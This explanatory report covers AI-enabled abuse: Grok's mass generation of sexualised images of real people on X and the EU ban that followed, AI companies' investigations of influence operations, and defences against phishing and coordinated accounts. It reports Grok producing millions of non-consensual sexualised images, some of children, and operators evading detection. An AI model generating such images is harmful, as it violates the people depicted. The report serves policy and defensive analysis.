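Unlike fraud and propaganda, a sexualised image of a real person does harm even when everyone knows it is fake, because making and sharing it without consent is itself the abuse. Classmates who can tell that a picture is AI-made may still pass it around, and the person shown has to face them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about sexual image abuse in general, in which researchers found isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress.

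Volume therefore matters more directly than in the earlier cases. Most phishing emails fail and most propaganda posts have few readers, but every one of these images wrongs the person in it, even if few people see it. The attacker also doesn't need to know what would persuade the target, who may never receive the image. Labelling content as AI-generated is a common defence against deception, but it helps very little here.

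Private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexually explicit AI fakes of real people on the anonymous forum 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues call this a shift, but the earlier research covered dedicated websites and collections of models, so the change in sources may explain part of the difference.

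### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and from December 2025 users could ask it to edit a photograph someone else had posted. Its reply appeared in the same conversation, so making an image also published it, often where the person shown would see it.

On 31 December Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that Grok had posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

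Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The *Times* had AI models sort a large set of images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Estimate |
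|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
| Genevieve Oh | Images from 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The estimates are fairly consistent. Oh's rate would give about 160,000 images a day, and the *Times* figure averages 200,000. CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children.

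CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images has a small sampling error. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images sampled counted as sexualised, which gives a margin of about 30,000 either side. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000, but with sampling error alone the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

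How to interpret CCDH's estimate depends more on its definitions than on sampling error. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the images did not have to show nudity. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so the count does not establish that the images were non-consensual. Some users, including Musk, edited pictures of themselves, and one person could appear in many images.

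Still, most requests were probably about someone other than the person making them. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European non-profit, found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts. In its sample of 20,000 images from around the new year, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those were women.

### Restrictions on Grok

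On 8 January X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the feature instead of removing it. A week later X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

The share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, so X apparently tightened its safeguards before announcing them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could generate far more explicit images in private.

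Removing existing images was slower. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

Fontana and colleagues measured how much of the problem remained between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Leaving out 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person shown lowers the figure to 2.94%.

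Those two figures understate the uncertainty. Judging whether an image is intimate is partly subjective, and only one person reviewed the flagged cases, to spare others from seeing them. The researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be about 5.8%.

The fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than CCDH. The drop that AI Forensics observed is better evidence that the restrictions reduced the abuse, though they clearly did not end it. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases that remained, so banning even a handful of accounts could have made a noticeable difference.

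Other image tools seem to have avoided abuse on this scale. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* argues that basic safeguards can work, because abuse of tools such as ChatGPT has been far less visible. However, ChatGPT's images are private unless a user shares them, so outsiders would find it harder to see similar abuse there.

### The response of regulators

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator, began its own investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later. Some governments lifted their blocks after the company added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

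The Commission also opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AI Forensics identified two gaps in that law. The law applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own app and website. It also assumes that users create harmful content and platforms host it, whereas Grok both generated the images and posted them.

### How the ban became law

The EU already had a law on AI systems themselves, the AI Act. In November 2025, before the Grok episode, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament then proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls the ban the "Grok amendment".

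Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

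### What the ban forbids

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second condition covers general image tools like Grok, including its separate app and website. Suitable safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

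A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material, not by producing it accidentally. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose. This is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the Omnibus did not change it. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore probably falls outside the ban, although national criminal law may apply.

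The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app maker with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000. That is a weak deterrent if the business is very profitable, so it will matter more whether regulators can take the app off the market.

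### Too broad or too narrow

A ban on tools can also affect lawful images. Artists, doctors and adult performers have legitimate reasons to create nudes, but a company that fears a large fine may block them all. The European Parliament and Council reply that the ban is closely tailored and a justified limit on free expression. It exempts images made with consent, people who cannot be identified, cartoonish bodies and certain medical uses. Investigators and safety testers may also generate illegal material where national law allows it.

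These exceptions answer most of the objection to the text of the ban, but companies may still block all nudity because that is cheaper than checking consent. A tool intended for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, so an adult performer might have to prove their identity to an AI company.

The ban also does not cover realistic images of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and there is no sexual activity. It would therefore have allowed many of the bikini pictures Grok made in the episode that prompted the ban, even though they count towards the three million. AI Forensics had argued that such pictures are harmful too, as are fakes that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A wider ban would protect more people, but it would be harder to distinguish what it prohibits from ordinary photo editing, including apps for trying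 on clothes.

The Regulation also leaves unclear how well a general tool's safeguards must work. It requires them to reflect the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the risk, but sets no acceptable failure rate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Enforcement abroad

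The AI Act applies to providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But it is hard to collect a fine from an anonymous app maker on another continent. The EU can more easily put pressure on the companies that help people find nudification apps. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how these apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it.

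Enforcement inside the EU is incomplete too. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Belgium's draft law had no date for a vote. These national gaps matter less for a system built into a very large platform, such as Grok on X, because the Commission can enforce the rules there itself.

### Banning tools or removing images

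The US Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, applies after someone has made the image. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

| Situation | EU ban on tools | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| App designed to undress people | Forbidden | Not covered |
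| General image tool with weak safeguards | Forbidden if it can readily make such images | Not covered |
| Intimate fake posted on a platform | No removal duty, but the Digital Services Act has one for illegal content | Platform must remove it on request; the person who posted it may face prosecution |
| Intimate fake made for private use and never shared | Tool may be illegal, but its user is probably not covered | Not covered |

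Removal helps people whatever tool the attacker used, and it deals with images already online, which a tool ban does not. But the person shown has to find the image first, and others may have copied it by then. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make these images, notes that the Act applies only to platforms and people who share the images. It therefore does not cover a large part of the supply chain, including those who teach others, promote tools or request images.

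A legal duty can still change how platforms behave. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which researchers reported sexual images on X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed similar content reported for copyright infringement. Copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to act, and the Take It Down Act is meant to give them a similar one for intimate images. Its effect will depend on the Federal Trade Commission, which must enforce the removal duty.

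Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) examines three websites after the House of Representatives passed the Act and MrDeepFakes, a leading forum for such material, shut down. Activity on the sites was at least as high as a statistical estimate of what it would have been without these events. The two events came too close together to separate their effects, and users of the closed forum may have moved to these sites. The research also predates the removal duty, so it cannot show whether that duty works.

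There is no comparable evidence for the EU ban. It has applied for only a few days, and nobody has measured its results.

### Models on private computers

Neither law can do much once someone has an open-weight image model on their own computer. No company sees the requests, no app store can remove the program, and no platform is involved until somebody posts the result. Cui and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion family of open models had produced 42.7% of the images in their 4chan collection, and that Wan, another open model, had produced 66.5% of the videos. Open-weight models are evidently good enough for this purpose, even though they trail the best closed ones.

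The EU can still act before people download a model. Developers of open-weight models are subject to the ban and can, for example, remove sexual images from the training data. Websites that host models are another possible point of control. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes tens of thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion and another model, Flux, that were fine-tuned to make intimate images without consent. Such a variant is a much clearer target than the general model behind it, whose developer can argue that fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". But removing a variant from a website does not delete the copies people already have.

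A ban on convenient tools can still help. Running a model at home takes some effort, while Grok let anyone on X make an image by replying to a post, and the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell quickly when X restricted Grok. But some of those users may have moved to other tools, and the figures from X don't measure how many.

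## How AI companies find and ban malicious users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ investigators who look for attackers among their models' users, and the companies publish some of the cases found. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations that had used ChatGPT, one from Russia and one from Iran.

### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

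The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They used the false name Mia Clark to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

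Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. However, they mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models.

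In one scheme, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose followers many Poles blame for wartime massacres. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them. OpenAI confirmed that the articles exist, but the evidence that schools took part comes from the operators, who also took credit for things they had not done.

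The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, offered editors articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles in English, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) gives the example of Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelancer whose column on the war ran in a small Florida newspaper. Similar articles under his name appeared in Middle East Monitor and on Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that one of the personas had posted in its community section, which staff do not review before publication.

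OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message spreads beyond the campaign's own accounts. A campaign rates a 4 if mainstream media cover its message and a 5 if well-known people amplify it.

| Activity | Rating | Reach found |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation | 5 | Press coverage in two countries, fact-checks, official denials and a politician's reaction |
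| Iranian articles | 4 | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has rated 5. But the rating does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, and one politician's reaction can raise the rating of a campaign that few people noticed. The number of Facebook followers also doesn't show how many people read the posts.

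The two Iranian ratings are useful to compare because the same operators used the same model for both activities. They produced the comments in batches and got almost no response. They produced only six or seven articles a month, a tiny fraction of DC Weekly's output, but these appeared in outlets that already had readers. OpenAI says that among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

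The model therefore helped more with the articles' fluency than with their volume. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who first investigated DC Weekly, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Even so, OpenAI found that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### From first signal to ban

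Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a better idea of what they involve by describing an earlier case, in which the company banned users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel.

The first lead can come from detection software, staff who enforce the company's rules, partner organisations or public material. In the Burke case, the first lead was a set of AI-generated social media posts. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That request is harder to explain innocently than writing in Russian or using a VPN,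 which many people do for legitimate reasons.

Investigators then look for related accounts. One Burke user generated German posts that appeared on a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). Another generated the logo for that channel and for several others, and both users promoted the institute. Separate email addresses and internet connections would not have hidden this link. OpenAI (2025) says its approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This may help investigators detect scam conversations, which filters miss when they check one message at a time.

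Companies disclose far less about the automated part of the process, such as how many accounts their software flags and how many of those flags are mistaken. They have good reason to keep secret the exact signals that trigger a flag, because attackers who knew them would avoid them. Publishing the totals seems less likely to help attackers.

In the Burke case, much of the investigation took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties, so someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. None of the articles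 on the website came from OpenAI's models, so a company that examined only its own models' output would have missed most of the operation.

Attribution is often the least certain step. OpenAI concluded that the Burke accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it could not determine how they were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. It suspected that a firm for hire was behind Bogus Bylines, but could not identify the firm.

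The evidence on Dark Clark pointed to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian oligarch behind the Internet Research Agency. Dark Clark's operators had claimed credit for stunts previously linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But they also claimed successes that were not theirs, so this evidence is weak, and OpenAI did not name a culprit.

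After banning the accounts, an AI company can use what it learned to improve its detection software. It may also pass its findings to governments and other companies. It needs their help because it cannot delete a LinkedIn post or withdraw a newspaper article.

Sometimes the model refuses a request before anyone closes the account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those reports led OpenAI to discover a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

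Such paperwork has become one of the companies' best sources of information. The internal reports from Dark Clark described who the operators were targeting and what they believed they had achieved. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts linked to China that had ChatGPT polish work reports discussing how to keep their operation secure. Social networks rarely get such detail about an operation because they have only the finished posts.

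### New abilities or cheaper labour

No company publishes a reliable figure for how often AI gives attackers new abilities. In January 2025, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* reported that government-backed attackers were getting more done with Gemini but had not yet developed new abilities. OpenAI's cases from October 2026 fit that description well.

Anthropic's cases from 2026 are more alarming, especially in hacking. Its September report covers seven kinds of misuse, from scams and influence operations to surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic tries to judge how much harm AI added, which it calls "uplift", from the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The report describes individuals and small groups who attacked many organisations at once, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In one break-in, the attackers went from one stolen login token to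 full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The heading describes the techniques fairly but understates the change for the people using them. Stealing a company's customer records is an old crime, but someone who could not have done it alone has gained an ability, and so has a group that can now attack ten companies in the time it once needed for one.

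Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and not typical, so they cannot show how common such gains are. It has also analysed a larger group, the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to create attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure does not measure how many users could have built the tools without AI.

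These reports describe many large-scale operations. Besides the Chinese dating apps, Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and other secrets that developers had left in the code.

Malicious users also tailor their efforts to individuals, though mostly in simple ways. The Burke operators replied to individual writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, and usually asked them to follow the institute. The accounts in OpenAI's June report invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage one influencer to criticise the United States. Russian spies in Anthropic's report went further, combining guest records stolen from hotels with data from the guests' own devices to decide whom to pursue.

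The same spies also learned from feedback. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers can run these tests as often as they like and get results almost immediately. Learning what persuades people is much slower, because tests that measure clicks or payments need large samples.

Company reports are unlikely to reveal models trained on people's reactions. An attacker would probably train an open-weight model on private or rented hardware, where OpenAI and Anthropic would not see it.

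### What the companies miss

Attackers often use several models, and each company sees only its own part of an operation. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), attackers in the cases OpenAI reported in October 2025 typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same pattern for a Chinese influence operator.

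Watching accounts also works badly when attackers use somebody else's account. One group in Anthropic's report stole a company's key to an AI service, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any misuse would have appeared to come from the company whose key was stolen.

The companies also decide which cases to publish. They benefit from looking vigilant, so they have less reason to report an attacker they took a year to notice. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, more investigators or a greater willingness to publish.

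Outsiders sometimes find misuse by other means, as they did with DC Weekly. In July 2026, investigators at INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic, though they could not tell whether Dark Clark had used those accounts. Such cases do not show how much misuse remains undetected. A company could estimate how often it misses misuse by paying testers to run harmless imitation campaigns and counting how many its investigators caught.

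Only the company can see the prompts, but journalists can check what operators put online. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author by the Burke Institute, and she had not known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank, but the false listings are strong evidence that it was not.

### Where banned users can go

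A banned user can open a new account, switch to another company or download an open-weight model. OpenAI mentions one operator that it caught in 2024 and Anthropic caught in 2025. The operator may have moved to Anthropic because of the ban, or may have been using both companies' services from the start.

Open-weight models are the more serious problem because no provider can ban their users. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

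How much those months matter depends on the task. A propagandist who wants fluent English can manage with an old model, as DC Weekly did with GPT-3. A hacker looking for unknown software flaws gains more from the newest model, and a six-month delay gives defenders time to find and fix some of those flaws first.

The three-month figure applies only to the best open-weight model, which may need far more computing power than a small fraudster owns. The fraudster can rent access to the model, but the company providing that access may keep logs.

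Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT even though open-weight models could have edited their reports and articles competently. They may have valued convenience over secrecy, or not expected a ban to disrupt their work much. These two cases cannot show which models most operators choose, because OpenAI never sees those who avoid its services.

### What exposure costs an operation

Exposing an organisation sets its operators back more than banning its ChatGPT account, and OpenAI argues that even minor use of AI can expose a whole operation. In the Burke case, a few promotional posts led investigators to the institute. Its website existed by February 2025 but published nothing until that October, according to Fortune, so the operators got less than eleven months of use from it before OpenAI exposed them.

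Exposure also lets other people act. Editors can search their archives for the seven Iranian bylines, and the researchers in Latin America can stop working for Mia Clark. A research centre with paid staff, or an invented journalist with a record of published work, takes longer to rebuild than a site like DC Weekly.

This advantage may shrink. Even a small open-weight model can edit an operator's report to a superior, and other operators can learn from every published case not to use ChatGPT for their paperwork. The companies could then lose some of their most revealing evidence while attackers continued to use the leading models for harder tasks.

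### The privacy cost

To find a few attackers, companies have to monitor many people who have done nothing wrong. Because attackers are rare, most alarms would probably be false. On a service with 100 million users, software that wrongly flagged one honest user in 1,000 would flag about 100,000 honest users. Unless further automated checks cleared most of them, investigators would have to read private conversations from all 100,000, which might include medical worries or confidential work.

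Some honest users look much more suspicious than others. An exiled Iranian journalist might write prompts in Persian, connect through a VPN, ask ChatGPT to improve an article about the war and then draft a pitch to an American editor. The operators of Bogus Bylines did all of this. A journalist in danger might even publish under a false name, so an investigator would need evidence from outside the conversation to distinguish the journalist from the operators.

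A mistaken ban would deprive the journalist of a useful tool, but a mistaken report to a government could do far more harm, especially if it revealed the journalist's identity or sources. Companies can reduce the risk by restricting which staff may read flagged conversations, removing personal details before sharing findings, and letting users appeal bans. Appeals do not help people who never learn that someone has read their conversations or passed them on.

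## Defences on platforms, in inboxes and at banks

An attacker who uses AI to write a message still has to deliver it, win the target's trust and obtain a login or a payment. Email providers, social networks and banks can interfere at these steps without knowing where the text came from. They can therefore act against attackers who run downloaded models, whom a ban by an AI company does not stop.

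### What 43 specialists expected

Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues asked 43 specialists how generative AI was changing trust and safety, the work of keeping harmful content and behaviour off online services (*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Google, held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

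In every field, the specialists saw attackers producing more material, faster and with less skill. A scammer who once messaged a few people could instead supervise chatbots from a dashboard. Some content had also become harder to recognise. One specialist described generated landscapes containing fragments of terrorist propaganda that followers noticed but moderation systems missed.

The specialists disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, mostly because their fields work differently. Platforms find known images of child abuse by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints. This worked while the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list. A child-safety specialist said reports sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. The scam specialists expected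 the existing balance between scammers and anti-fraud teams to hold, because those teams already used AI too. The election specialists thought AI might change little, since defenders had been losing before it arrived.

Most hoped that models would sort reports, read languages that moderators do not speak, spare people from looking at the worst images, and trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. They also worried that if software removed all the obvious hate speech, a company might dismiss the people who understood the coded kind. A model that refuses every request about children is useless to a child-safety team, which may then have to use an open-weight model, as attackers do.

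These are expectations rather than measured results. In one exercise, the researchers asked participants to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm two years later, so hopeful answers were to be expected. The evidence is better for defences in inboxes and at banks.

### Limiting the damage of a click

A phishing email often leads to a fake login page. The target types a password there, and the attacker enters it on the real site. A one-time code sent by text message adds only some protection, because the attacker can collect the code through the same fake page and use it within seconds.

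A passkey replaces the password, which a target could be tricked into giving away, with a pair of matching keys that the target's device creates for one website. The site stores the public key, and the device or a password manager keeps the private one. At each login the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature. The browser only uses the key at the site's real address, so even if a tailored email persuades the target to visit a lookalike page, that page gets nothing an attacker could use to log in.

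Passkeys don't stop every attack. Many sites still accept a password when the passkey fails, so an attacker can target the password instead. A scam email asking for payment of a fake invoice doesn't require a login. Passkeys would not have stopped EvilTokens either, because its victims logged in on Microsoft's real website and unknowingly approved the attacker's access. An organisation can prevent that attack by switching off the login method it exploits for staff who don't need it.

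Removing personal information from the web would hinder attackers earlier, when they look for something to mention. In the university phishing experiment, searches found nothing about almost half the addresses, so the models had no facts to tailor emails to those people. But staff with short profiles clicked as often as those with medium ones, which suggests that a few facts are enough and that deleting half of a person's details would achieve little. A university or law firm also has good reasons to publish who works there. It could more easily remove details that outsiders rarely need, such as who approves payments. The experiment did not test deletion, which also does nothing about stolen records.

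### Awareness training

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of such tests on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer had randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page.

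Across the ten test emails, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Four of the emails show how much depended on the bait:

| Subject of the test email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

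Training made almost no difference to how many staff clicked on the most tempting email, about holiday policy. The same was true of one of the least tempting, about an Outlook password, which roughly 2% clicked on with or without training. The average improvement was only 1.7 percentage points. An attacker may need only one employee to click, and if 100 out of 1,000 would do so without training, 83 still would with it.

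More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though people who finish one may be more careful anyway. The compulsory annual course made no detectable difference, however recently someone had taken it.

Other large trials are no more encouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons given to people after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not help and could make them more susceptible. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Their untrained group had only 462 people,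 so they could easily have missed an effect as small as 1.7 percentage points.

Rozema and Davis also rated their test emails for difficulty. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, which had visible mistakes and little connection to the recipient's work, and 15.0% for hard ones, which had few mistakes and a believable subject. Language models are good at writing the hard kind, so they may increase clicks by more than training reduces them.

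*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), by contrast, reports that continuous training halved susceptibility in six to eight months. The click rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The August rate may be low partly because many people are on holiday then, and easier test emails can also cause a decline over time. In the San Diego trial, click rates ranged from under 2% to over 30% depending on the email.

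Training may also be aimed at the wrong problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns of test phishing emails at a university with 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. If they are right, an employer would do better to give frequent clickers stronger technical protection than to show them the same lesson again. Lessons that appealed to emotion or clearly asked people to report suspicious emails seemed to work better, but each lesson came with a different test email, so the effect of the lesson is hard to separate from the effect of the email.

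Employees' reports of suspicious emails deserve more attention than they get. Lain and colleagues found that employees could together detect new phishing campaigns quickly and keep reporting over long periods. Warnings attached to suspicious emails also worked. In Rozema and Davis's trial, somebody reported the test email before any colleague clicked in 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the group. An early report lets the security team delete the other copies. If a model has worded every copy differently, the team has to search for a shared sender or link instead of the same wording.

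### Accounts that act together

A social network has a better chance of detecting fake accounts by looking for many that behave alike, because it can rarely tell from one well-written post whether the author is a real person.

One common method compares accounts in pairs. Suppose users post 10,000 different links in a day and two accounts each post ten of them. If both chose at random, the chance of five or more links in common would be less than one in a trillion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a search through all of them would probably find no such match by chance. Real users do not choose at random, because many share the day's biggest story. The software therefore gives more weight to obscure links, and to links that both accounts posted within seconds of each other. It then connects the pairs that match too closely and looks for clusters. Investigators can do the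 same with images, hashtags or wording.

According to Schroeder and colleagues, the main advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide whether a post is true. The platform acts against an account for pretending to be independent, whatever opinion it expresses.

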